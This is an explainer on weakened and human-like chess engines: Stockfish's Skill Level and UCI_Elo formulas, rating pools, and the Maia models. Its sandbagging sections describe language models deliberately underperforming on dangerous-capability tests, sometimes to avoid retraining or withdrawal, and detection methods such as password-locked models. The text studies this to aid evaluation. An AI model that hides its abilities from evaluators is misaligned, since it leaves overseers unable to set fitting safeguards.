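# What weakened and human-like game engines show about deliberate AI underperformance

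## Playing strength, ratings and deliberate underperformance

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Most people want an opponent they can sometimes beat, so programmers also supply weaker versions. Some programmers limit the program's calculation or make it err at random. Others train a network to copy the moves of human players at a given level, and a few have built programs designed to lose.

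Researchers who test language models similarly worry that a model with a dangerous ability might score low on the test meant to reveal it, a behaviour they call sandbagging. Weakened game programs offer a way to study underperformance in players whose real strength is known.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess program, or engine, chooses a move by searching, which means looking ahead through possible lines of play, and by evaluating the positions it reaches. The documentation of Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, explains search using a procedure called minimax. The engine goes through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It gives the position at the end of each line a number, called the evaluation, which is high if White stands better and low if Black does. It then works backwards, taking the highest available number when it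 is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's. Depth is the length of the lines in half-moves, so finding a forced mate in five takes a depth of nine, because one side makes five moves and the other makes four.

Plain minimax, which searches every line, becomes impractical beyond a depth of about eight or ten half-moves, even at millions of positions per second. Engines therefore drop unpromising branches, search doubtful ones only briefly, and follow forcing moves such as checks further than the rest. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 follows an average of only about 1.5 moves per half-move. At that rate, a search to depth 50 visits about 600 million positions, whereas following 30 moves at every step would mean visiting a 74-digit number of positions. Selective search occasionally overlooks a short mate that plain minimax would have found, so even an engine at full strength makes mistakes,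 though they are hardly human ones.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search. As *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains, the network takes in a position and returns a value, which estimates how the game will end, and a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move. The search then simulates many continuations, using the policy to favour likely moves and the value to score the positions it reaches. The network starts with random settings. The program plays itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. Search makes the play slightly better than earlier games in the training data, so each batch gives the network better games to learn from.

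The policy can also play on its own by choosing its most probable move. Maia, a family of chess networks trained on human games, plays this way.

Human skill does not limit how strong an engine can become through self-play. AlphaZero surpassed the Stockfish of its day after four hours of chess training, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after eight hours of Go training. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. The developers of Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, describe it as stronger than any human even on old hardware, and on the best machines it searches over 500 million positions per second. Stockfish 19, whose evaluation network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, gained up to another 44 rating points in tests.

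Engines express evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An advantage of 1.00 used to mean roughly one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers now set the scale so that the engine wins half its games from a +1.00 position against an equally strong opponent. Centipawn loss measures how much a single move worsens the evaluation. If the best move keeps an advantage of 0.50 and the player picks one that leads to −0.70, the loss is 120 centipawns.

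Stockfish's developers fitted the conversion to games between copies of their own engine, and a beginner who is a pawn ahead has very different prospects. Stockfish also does not label moves as blunders, so websites and researchers set their own thresholds, often a drop of ten percentage points or more in the chance of winning.

### What a rating measures

Centipawn loss grades moves. Playing strength is a matter of results, and the usual measure is the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. It rests on a formula for the score that player A should expect against player B, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

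E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Ra and Rb are the two ratings. Suppose A has 1700 and B has 1500. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so A's expected score per game is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, A should score about 76 points from wins and draws combined. The international chess federation's table (FIDE, 2023) also gives .76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points, though it differs slightly from the formula at larger gaps (.92 instead of .91 at a gap of 400).

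After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the rule in the same form. K caps the change, and FIDE sets it at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. With a K of 20, the favourite in the example gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss.

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players linked by games, directly or through common opponents, and somebody has to set the level of each pool by convention.

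Rating conventions differ widely. FIDE rates tournament games in which each player has at least an hour, and it removes anyone who falls below 1400 from its list. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that the online server uses a newer method called Glicko-2 and starts everyone at 1500. That is close to the Lichess median, so a player rated 1500 is ordinary there but would be near the bottom of FIDE's list with the same number.

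Engine lists are also separate rating pools, and they disagree with each other. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 points on one list and 3829 on another, although the same group of volunteers runs both and both cover chess with shuffled starting positions. Ratings also depend on the software that calculates them from game results. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, compared two well-known engine lists that agree at around 3500 points but differ by about 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs, and attributed the gap to their different rating programs.

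The Computer Chess Index (2026) offers a direct comparison, because its maintainers enter the same bots on their own engine scale and on Lichess. Three of the bots run Stockfish 18 at different strengths, and a fourth moves at random. These are their blitz ratings in May 2026:

| Bot | Computer Chess Index | Lichess |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18, strongest | 3582 | 2981 |
| Stockfish 18, middle | 3083 | 2628 |
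| Stockfish 18, weakest | 1427 | 1685 |
| Random mover | 0 | 446 |

The strongest and weakest Stockfish bots are 2155 points apart on the engine scale but 1296 apart on Lichess, so subtracting a constant will not convert one column into the other. The maintainers fitted a straight line (divide the engine rating by 1.8225, then add 987) but have not adopted it. It would rate the random mover at 987, more than 500 points too high.

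Full-strength engines are even harder to rate on a human scale. At a gap of 800 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker side about one point per hundred games. Stockfish's developers call a FIDE-style rating for their engine almost impossible, because a human would have to keep playing it until they had a few draws and wins. An advertised level of "1500" therefore means little without knowing which opponents the program played and at what speed.

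### Sandbagging in chess and in AI

Ratings also give people a reason to play badly. *What is a Sandbagger?*, a help page on Chess.com, defines sandbagging as losing on purpose to lower one's rating, often to enter a weaker tournament and win its prizes. Sandbagging is hard to prove. In July 2025 FIDE's ethics commission banned a player for six months. TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Bans Former Chinese Chess Prodigy For Sandbagging*, called this probably the first sanction of its kind. According to the ruling, reproduced in Chessdom's *Li Haoyu with a 6 months worldwide ban* (2025), the player had lost 13 games in a row with plenty of time left on the clock, and their rating had dropped from 2379 to 1979 in a year. Two of the three members saw intentional defeat as the only plausible explanation. The third pointed to the player's ten-year break from competition and found no solid evidence of intent.

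A statistical analysis of the moves might have settled the matter, and the file contained one by Kenneth Regan, the federation's expert on cheating. The panel set it aside because the investigators had not relied on it. Regan had also warned that the model was not validated for extremely weak play. Chess officials have much less experience judging suspiciously weak play than catching suspiciously strong play.

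In AI research, sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on an evaluation, deliberately or because of training, though usage varies. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reserves the word for deliberate suppression. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities, and studies models that one of the project's teams had trained to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) traces the AI sense of the word to experiments in which the model was simply told to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information.

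AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a high score triggers stricter safeguards. Taylor and colleagues warn that if a model scores below its ability, a company may release it with too few safeguards without anyone knowing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI obliges its signatories to test in ways that minimise both deception by the model and under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out a model's full ability through methods such as better prompts or further training.

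A model might also have a reason to underperform deliberately. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that displaying dangerous skills could lead to a model being scrutinised more closely, retrained or withdrawn from use. To hold back for these reasons, a model must recognise that it is being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. In some experiments, models have scored lower after being told that a high score would restrict their deployment.

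### Three questions for the evidence

A system that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, can reveal itself by scoring too low. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows this reasoning from tests that psychologists use to catch faked memory loss. On a two-choice test, a person who remembers nothing gets about half the answers right by guessing. Someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them. To sandbag convincingly, a system has to aim for a believable score and hit it. With chess engines, one can measure in Elo points how far the system misses its target.

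Two players can have the same rating but play very differently. One might make middling moves all game, while the other plays like a grandmaster but occasionally gives away a queen. A rating therefore doesn't show whether the play resembles real weakness at that level.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) argues for tests for sandbagging that use only a model's behaviour, since an outside evaluator may have no access to its internals. The ethics commission was in a similar position. Taylor and colleagues note that an evaluator can sometimes restore a model's full performance without being able to say whether it was sandbagging, because honest models may improve under the same treatment.

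Games suit these questions mainly because an engine's full ability is known. Anyone can remove the limits from a weakened Stockfish and see how well it plays. Networks like Maia are an awkward exception, since a network that has only learned to predict human moves may have no greater strength to uncover. A language model's full ability is usually uncertain, so researchers need a substitute measure. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses the model's score on a plain version of the task, and compares it with the score when a note presents the task as a dangerous-capability evaluation. Taylor and colleagues use password-locked models, which are trained to do badly unless the input contains a set password, so supplying the password reveals their full ability. Chess also allows a strong engine to grade every move, whereas most language model evaluations only mark answers right or wrong. Online servers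 hold many millions of games by people of every level, so researchers can compare a weakened engine's play with that of genuinely weak players.

An engine such as a weakened Stockfish has no motive to play badly or hide its strength. Its makers decide that it will play badly and by how much. Its games can show what underperformance looks like and how precisely someone can control it, but not whether a language model would underperform of its own accord. Taylor and colleagues list some routes to sandbagging that also need no motive in the model, and a weakened engine most resembles these. A malicious developer could train a model to fail certain tests, or a botched attempt to erase dangerous knowledge could lower the model's score while leaving the knowledge in place.

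## Weakening an engine with search limits and random errors

A programmer can weaken a chess engine by cutting its search short or by adding errors to its evaluation. Stockfish's built-in strength setting instead lets the engine score several moves, then makes the choice between them partly random.

### Limits on the search

A program that runs Stockfish can limit its search by depth, thinking time or nodes (the positions the search visits), according to *UCI & Commands*, the manual for Stockfish's text interface. If the program sets more than one limit, the search stops at the first one it reaches. With a time limit, Stockfish plays better on a faster computer. A node limit avoids this. For this reason, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) gave Stockfish 100,000 nodes per move and no clock when they tested chess-playing language models against it in *Mixture of Masters*.

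The limits have to be very tight to bring a modern engine near human level. In one sample run in the manual, Stockfish searched from the opening position and reached depth 5 after 174 nodes, depth 10 after about 21,000 and depth 12 after about 41,000. It reached depth 12 in less than a fifth of a second.

Even a search to depth 1 takes captures into account. When Stockfish reaches its depth limit, it runs a second, narrower search, called quiescence search, which mostly follows captures until the exchanges are over. A depth-limited engine therefore rarely makes the beginner's mistake of leaving a piece where the opponent can simply take it, though it may walk into a trap that needs a few quiet moves to prepare. When the developers of Maia compared depth-limited Stockfish with human players move by move, Stockfish matched the humans' moves less often than Maia's networks did.

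Turning a limit into a rating takes some care. Ferdy, in *UCI_Elo*, a 2019 discussion on the programmers' forum TalkChess, made an engine called Deuterium play itself at different node limits (500 against 1000, 1000 against 1500 and so on) and fitted this formula to the results:

rating = 297.12 × ln(nodes) − 976.7

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the nodes adds about 206 points. For a rating of 1500 the formula gives roughly 4,200 nodes. Deuterium was too strong at that limit against other engines set to 1500, so Ferdy changed the constant, which cut the limit to 305 nodes. The engine then measured 1384. The first limit was almost fourteen times the second, a difference of nearly 780 points by the formula. Self-play had shown how much strength each extra node added, but it couldn't show where the scale should start, and Ferdy had simply declared the 4,000-node version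 to be 1500.

Other programmers in the discussion slowed their engines down. McCain, a relative of Stockfish, searched about 50 nodes per second at its 1500 setting. Cheese paused briefly at regular node intervals and, at settings below 2000, also added random numbers to its evaluation.

### Noise in the evaluation

Replacing an engine's evaluation with random numbers can weaken it surprisingly little. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, another TalkChess discussion, one programmer wanted to reduce the engine Crafty's rating to 800 or less, but reported that it still played at about 1800 with a purely random evaluation. The programmer attributed this to mobility, the number of moves a side has available. Search picks the best score it finds, and the highest of thirty random numbers is usually larger than the highest of five. Lines that leave the engine with many moves and the opponent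 with few therefore tend to score well, and having more options is a real advantage in chess. Daniel Shawul tested the idea and reported terrible play, well below 1000. Shawul also objected that the other programmer's version had no skill setting of 0, so it kept a very small share of the real evaluation, which might account for some of its strength.

Noise also has to be repeatable. A contributor to *Reducing Strength* advised programmers to calculate each random value from the position's hash, a number used to identify it. The search then gets the same error each time it reaches that position. If the noise changed at every visit, a move could look good at one search depth and bad at the next only because of the noise.

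MadChess combines several methods. Madsen explains in *MadChess UCI_LimitStrength Algorithm* that the engine searches more slowly at lower ratings and ignores more of its positional knowledge. It also permits a blunder on a set percentage of moves and a smaller error on the rest, with a set size for each. It plays a worse move only if it finds one within the permitted range, so if the second-best move would lose the queen, it plays the best move.

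H. G. Muller suggested in the same discussion that an engine should overlook particular moves. The search would skip a move at first and become more likely to consider it as the game got closer to it. An engine built this way could miss the same threat several turns in a row, as people do, whereas independent random errors don't carry over from one turn to the next.

### How Stockfish's Skill Level chooses a move

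Stockfish's Skill Level runs from 0 to 20, and 20 is full strength. At any lower level, as Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, the engine scores at least four candidate moves and applies a random bias that favours the worse ones. The details are in the source code. Stockfish searches to depth 1, then to depth 2, then to depth 3 and so on. When it has finished depth 1 + level, ignoring any fraction in the level, it gives each candidate a bonus:

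weakness = 120 − 2 × level

bonus = (weakness × gap + delta × random) / 128

The gap is how far a candidate's score falls below the best score. Delta is the gap of the last candidate on the list, capped at one pawn. For each candidate, the program draws a new random whole number from 0 to one less than the weakness. It then adds each candidate's bonus to its score and picks the move with the highest total.

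The first part of the bonus involves no chance. It refunds a fixed share of the gap, which is 120/128 (about 94%) at level 0 and 82/128 (about 64%) at level 19. A bad move then needs only enough luck to cover the remainder. Putting the terms together gives the largest gap that luck can cover:

largest gap = delta × (weakness − 1) / (128 − weakness)

With delta at its maximum of one pawn, the result is 14.9 pawns at level 0, 3.5 at level 10 and 1.8 at level 19. These values use the engine's internal scale, which differs from the one it displays to users.

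The same rule was still in use in July 2026, when a developer fixed a fault in it. Next Chess Move, a website that tests development versions of Stockfish, reprints the note on the fix in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026). In endgames that Stockfish could look up in a database of solved positions, it ordered candidate moves by the database's ranking instead of by score. Delta could then become negative, and a weakened Stockfish sometimes crashed or returned an illegal move.

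In Stockfish's code, a level limits the depth at which the engine chooses its move, but not the depth of its search. The engine picks a move at depth 1 + level, stores it, and keeps searching until its time or another limit runs out. Then it plays the stored move. At level 0 it may search for a minute, reach a great depth, find that the stored move loses a piece, and play it anyway. If a limit stops the search before depth 1 + level, the engine applies the rule to the scores it has. Programmers have disagreed about whether the levels limit depth. In *How to dumb down/weaken/humanize an engine algorithmical*, one contributor described Stockfish as limiting its search depth and then penalising some lines, and another replied that the first had misread the code. Frisoni and colleagues describe the levels as a random disturbance of the candidates' scores.

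Extra time or a faster computer therefore doesn't make a low level stronger once the engine has reached the required depth. Frisoni and colleagues used levels 0 to 5, which choose at depths 1 to 6. Stockfish reaches depth 6 within a few thousand nodes, so their cap of 100,000 nodes would have made little or no difference to its moves. Time matters more at the highest levels, because scoring four lines takes time. Stockfish's *Useful data* puts the loss at about 199 Elo points for version 15.1 in games with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

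### A worked example

Suppose the search produces four candidate moves, scored in hundredths of an internal pawn. Move A is best, B is 20 worse, C is 150 worse, and D is 300 worse, roughly the loss of a knight. The gap between A and D exceeds one pawn, so delta is capped at 100.

At level 0, the fixed part of D's bonus is 120 × 300/128, or about 281, which leaves D only 19 behind A. The random part can be anything from 0 to 93. If the random number drawn is 40 for A and 70 for D, A gains 31 and D gains 55, which puts D about 4 points ahead. Unless B or C has a higher total, Stockfish plays D and gives away the knight.

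At level 19 the refund on D is about 192, so it remains 108 behind. The random part now reaches 63 at most, and D can never win. Working through all the possible draws gives these approximate chances:

| Candidate | Gap to best | Behind after refund, level 0 | Chance, level 0 | Behind after refund, level 19 | Chance, level 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 34% | 0 | 61% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 32% | 7 | 39% |
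| C | 150 | 9 | 21% | 54 | 0.3% |
| D | 300 | 19 | 12% | 108 | never |

By default, the program never plays the fifth-best move at any level, because it calculates bonuses only for the four candidates. In a position with 35 legal moves, level 0 can play only four of them. A user can lengthen the list with a separate option called MultiPV, but can't shorten it below four. The list is shorter only when the position has fewer than four legal moves.

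The error sizes in the table are based on the engine's own scores when it chooses a move. At level 0 the engine searches only to depth 1 and may rate a losing move as one of the best, so the real mistake can be much larger than the table shows. At level 19 it searches to depth 20, and its scores are far more reliable.

### From a requested rating to a level

Many users never see the levels. They ask for a rating through an option called UCI_Elo, and Stockfish converts it to a level, which may be a fraction. It first works out how far the request lies between the lowest permitted rating, 1320, and the highest, 3190:

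e = (rating − 1320) / 1870

level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.311438

The program replaces a negative result with 0 and anything above 19 with 19. For a rating of 1500, e is 0.096 and the level is 1.49. The whole-number part sets the depth of the choice, here 2, and the fraction only adjusts the weakness, here to 117. The formulas give the following settings:

| Requested rating | Level | Depth of choice | Largest gap luck can cover (pawns) |
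|---|---|---|---|
| 1320 | 0 | 1 | 14.9 |
| 1500 | 1.49 | 2 | 10.6 |
| 2000 | 4.18 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 2500 | 6.85 | 7 | 4.8 |
| 3000 | 13.75 | 14 | 2.6 |
| 3190 | 18.38 | 19 | 1.8 |

Developers added fractional levels because the steps between whole levels were large. In tests reprinted in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* (2019), level 10.5 was about 68 Elo points stronger than level 10, and level 11 was about 144 points stronger than level 10. At fractional levels, that version switched at random between the two neighbouring whole levels. A later change, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20211031-2143* (2021), removed this extra randomness.

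Joost VandeVondele introduced UCI_Elo in July 2019, two weeks after the fractional levels. According to the note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), VandeVondele ran a tournament between seventeen Stockfish settings and two other engines, with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. VandeVondele fixed the rating of one of the other engines, goldfish, at 2000, approximately its rating on the CCRL engine list, and measured the remaining ratings relative to it. Every setting came within 45 points of its target. According to the note, all of them matched within the margin of error, but two were just outside it in the note's own table.

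VandeVondele acknowledged that the calibrated settings were consistent with one another but only loosely tied to CCRL ratings. Goldfish and sungorus, the other outside engine, were rated 200 points apart in the tournament but 300 points apart on CCRL.

The current formula is based on newer games between Stockfish at various levels and several versions of an engine called Stash. According to the manual, each side had two minutes plus one second per move. The ratings are anchored to CCRL's list for fast games. The ratings from 1320 to 3190 therefore describe results against other programs.

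Stockfish's minimum UCI_Elo is the measured strength of level 0. In *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*, posted when the minimum was slightly higher, a user asked why Stockfish would not go lower, since many people have lower ratings. One reply gave this explanation and added that some engines derived from Stockfish have extended the levels downwards. Another guessed that a program playing random moves would rate 1200. The Computer Chess Index rates its random mover at 0, so an engine could play much worse than Stockfish does at its weakest setting.

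Some of that strength comes from the candidate list, which excludes most of the terrible moves, and some from the evaluation network and the quiescence search, which work at full quality on every level. Developers have tried to make the lowest level weaker before. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20150129-2135* (2015), level 0 was still too strong for many beginners, judging by reviews of an Android chess app. The change it describes made level 0 about 170 points weaker and level 10 only 8 points weaker.

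### Lichess's eight computer levels

Lichess's computer opponent has eight levels and runs Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that also plays chess variants and accepts skill levels down to −20. The Lichess blog post *Stockfish level and its rating* gives the settings below and a set of Lichess ratings. The Lichess forum discussion *How strong are the stockfish levels?* gives the same skill levels and depths, except that it gives level 7 a skill of 15. Its rating estimates are for over-the-board classical chess.

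| Lichess level | Skill Level | Maximum depth | Maximum time | Blog's rating | Forum's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 5 | 50 ms | 800 | under 400 |
| 2 | −5 | 5 | 100 ms | 1100 | 500 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 150 ms | 1400 | 800 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 200 ms | 1700 | 1100 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 300 ms | 2000 | 1500 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 400 ms | 2300 | 1900 |
| 7 | 16 | 13 | 500 ms | 2700 | 2300 |
| 8 | 20 | 22 | 1000 ms | 3000 | 2800+ |

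Lichess combines limits on depth and time with the random choice of move. At levels 5, 6 and 7, the search stops before the depth at which Stockfish would normally make that choice. At skill 11, for instance, Stockfish would choose at depth 12, but the search stops at depth 8, so the engine uses the scores it has at that point. Level 8 involves no random choice. In *What is "Stockfish Level 8" on Lichess?* (2021), Fabian Fichter, who develops Fairy-Stockfish, confirmed that it runs at full skill for one second or until depth 22. The lower levels get some help in the opening. Level 2, for example, takes its opening moves from games by players rated 1000 to 1200, according to *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*

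If Fairy-Stockfish uses the same formula for negative skill levels, the weakness at skill −9 would be 138. Because that is more than 128, the refund would exceed the gap. In the worked example, the move that loses a knight would start 23 hundredths of a pawn ahead of the best move. Lichess's level 1 would then favour the worst of its four candidates. Engines built to lose do this more strongly, and they consider every legal move.

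### What the ratings mean for human opponents

The two sets of estimates for Lichess differ by at least 400 points at every level except the top one, and the difference between Lichess and over-the-board ratings can explain only part of that gap. The forum contributor admitted more or less inventing the figures for the three lowest levels. *Effectively estimating Stockfish Levels' ratings* says that earlier estimates either don't explain their method properly or give no source, and proposes to measure the levels in games against Chess.com's bots, though the bots' own ratings would then need checking. A chess teacher wrote in *Stockfish Level Settings on LiChess* that some pupils, still small children, had beaten level 5, which the blog rates at 2000.

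UCI_Elo has a sounder basis, but people often misread it as a human rating. Players in a discussion of Stockfish's 1500 setting assumed it was meant to imitate a 1500-rated person. Kaufman (2021) corrected them in *Stockfish 13 crushed and other 1500 elo engines*, explaining that Stockfish's developers had used engine ratings from CCRL and no human tests. The makers of Komodo Dragon, he added, do try to match human levels.

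The gap between engine and human ratings could be large. Marcel Vanthoor, author of the Rustic engine, found that programs rated 1200 to 1300 on CCRL often felt much stronger than a human rated 1200. Vanthoor also shared a conversion from an older post, FIDE = 0.7 × CCRL + 840, which would turn Stockfish's minimum of 1320 into 1764, the level of a solid club player. Nobody in the discussion could say whether the formula still held, but the Computer Chess Index shows a gap in the same direction at the bottom of the scale, where its weakest Stockfish bot rates about 260 points higher on Lichess than among engines.

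No single correction would work for every engine, because programmers do not agree on what the UCI_Elo setting means. Ferdy set eleven engines to 2300 and had them play each other at one minute per side plus one second per move. Their measured ratings ran from about 1980 to about 3190. With the setting at 1500, eleven engines ranged from about 900 to 2350. Each played only 100 to 200 games, so the margins of error are wide, but not nearly wide enough to explain gaps of 1,200 points or more. Replying to Chesskobra in *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, JoAnn Peeler reported testing two engines and also finding their settings "really off".

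Rasmus Althoff, who wrote the CT800 engine, said in *UCI_Elo* that its scale wasn't really calibrated to anything and existed so that weaker players could have fun. But CT800 does adjust for the speed of the game, by up to 50 points in either direction, since people make more mistakes when hurried. A low Stockfish level chooses its move at the same shallow depth in a two-minute game as in a two-hour one, so it is easier to beat in a slow game, where a human opponent plays better.

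Even with an accurate rating, the engine would not play like a person of that strength. One player in the discussion that Kaufman joined said Stockfish makes a different kind of error from human opponents rated around 1500. According to the player, these opponents misunderstand passed pawns and can't tell a good bishop from a bad one. They sometimes blunder a piece, but more often they overlook a move in a complicated position or fail to cope with attacks in two places at once.

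The selection rule explains much of the difference. In a quiet position the four best moves are often nearly equal, so even level 0 plays sensibly whichever one it picks. When only one move is good, however, the other three candidates are bad. Suppose the opponent has just captured the engine's queen, and only one candidate recaptures while the other three score nine pawns lower. Level 0 adds back most of that deficit, which leaves the three bad moves just 0.56 pawns behind, and the engine fails to recapture nearly one time in five. Most beginners would recapture at once, because an obvious recapture is the easiest kind of move for a person to find. Level 0 makes its worst mistakes in these positions, then returns to sensible moves in the next quiet one.

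## Chess models trained to play like humans of a given rating

"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" (2020) measured how often weakened engines choose the same moves as people. It also introduced Maia, a set of networks trained to predict human moves rather than to find the best ones.

### The 2020 Maia study

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) measured programs' move-matching accuracy, which is how often a program chooses the move a human played in the same position, using games from Lichess. They sorted the games into nine rating bins, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games between players in the same bin. They drew 10,000 test games from each bin, then dropped the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 test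 positions per bin.

The study first tested Stockfish at fifteen depth limits, from 1 to 15. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Greater depth did not always improve the match, since depth 1 did better than depth 5. But every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and depth 15 best predicted players' moves at almost every rating. The study did not test Stockfish's Skill Level setting.

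Another way to get weaker play is to use earlier versions of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that improves gradually as it trains. The best of eight versions matched 46% of human moves, but none predicted players of one level much better than those of another. One intermediate version matched about 40% of moves whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Maia uses the same type of network as Leela but is trained on human games instead of self-play games. It consists of nine models, each trained on 12 million games from a single rating bin. The same number of self-play games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Maia plays the move its network rates most likely, without searching ahead.

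| Program | Rating bin it matched best | Accuracy in that bin |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version shown | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version shown | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

The lowest score for any Maia model was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That equalled the best score of any Stockfish or Leela version on any group.

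### Rising curves and peaked curves

At every search depth, Stockfish predicts players' moves more accurately as their rating rises. Each Maia model is most accurate for players rated near those in its training games, and less accurate for players rated higher or lower.

A hypothetical position shows why the shapes differ. Suppose 30% of 1100-rated players and 60% of 1900-rated players find the best move, while 45% of the weaker group and 20% of the stronger choose a tempting mistake. A weakened engine plays the best move half the time and an arbitrary move otherwise. It matches people mostly by playing the best move, which gives about 15% agreement with the weaker players and 30% with the stronger. Adding more noise lowers both figures, but the engine still matches the stronger players more often. A model of 1100-rated players chooses the tempting mistake, so it matches 45% of the weaker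 group and 20% of the stronger.

A rising curve therefore suggests that a program matches people mainly on good moves, even if it often loses. A peak means the model has also learned the mistakes typical of one level.

Strong players are also easier to predict. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) found that its model's accuracy generally increased with the ratings of both players. This tilts every accuracy curve upwards, so a rising curve alone is fairly weak evidence. Maia 1100's falling curve is more convincing, because its accuracy drops on stronger players, who ought to be easier to predict.

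The University of Toronto CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, concluded that the blunders of 1100-rated players are partly predictable rather than purely random. Even when a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent could take it, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time. The group described depth-limited Stockfish, by contrast, as ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

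The Maia models still have much in common. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 chose the same move in 65% of the test positions, whereas Stockfish at depths 5 and 15 agreed in only 47%. An 800-point rating difference thus changed the most likely human move in about a third of positions.

### One network for every rating

Nine separate models can make inconsistent predictions. They might predict that players at one level will handle a position correctly, that players rated a hundred points higher will blunder, and that the next group up will get it right again, though people rarely improve that way. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, therefore trained a single network that takes both players' ratings as input, a method known as skill conditioning.

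Maia-2 has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each rating range: one for ratings up to 1000, one for each hundred points from there to 2000, and one for everything above. Training sets the numbers. The network turns the board into a stack of feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the position, and then combines them through a mechanism called attention. For each map it computes a query and a key. It compares the query of one map with the keys of all the others, and the better the fit, the more that other map contributes to the result. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the query:

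adjusted query = query + (player's embedding, opponent's embedding) × W

W is a grid of weights that the network also learns. The same board now produces different queries for players rated 1100 and 1900, so the network combines the features differently and can predict a different move for each.

On the original Maia test positions, Maia-2 predicted the human player's move 53.25% of the time on average, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia model. The gain in consistency across ratings was much larger. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted chance of the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale in 27% of positions with Maia-2, compared with about 1% with the old models. Changing the player's rating changed Maia-2's chosen move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6%.

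Maia-3 replaces the ranges with a continuous scale. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained just two embeddings for it, a weak one at rating 0 and a strong one at 5000. For a player rated k, the network mixes them:

embedding = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 1500 gives γ = 0.7, so the embedding is 70% weak and 30% strong. At 1510 the shares barely change, to 69.8% and 30.2%, whereas in Maia-2 the embedding changes abruptly when a player's rating crosses a multiple of 100. The method comes from Allie, a model introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), which used end points of 500 and 3000. Tang and colleagues had preferred separate ranges because human play does not change linearly with rating. In Maia-3, only the input is linear, and later layers can still turn equal steps in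 rating into unequal changes in play.

Maia-3 also handles each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and takes in the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Monroe and colleagues compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from blitz games:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the closest of the nine models | 92 in total | 51.6% |
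| Maia-2 | 23 | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, full size | 79 | 57.1% |

Part of the progress since Maia-2 comes from giving models a game's earlier moves, which can reveal a plan that the current position does not show. Tang and colleagues had left these out, judging that they had little effect on what people play next. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially as they added up to seven earlier positions, then levelled off. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) gave a small model the 20 most recent moves, and its accuracy rose by 5.24 percentage points.

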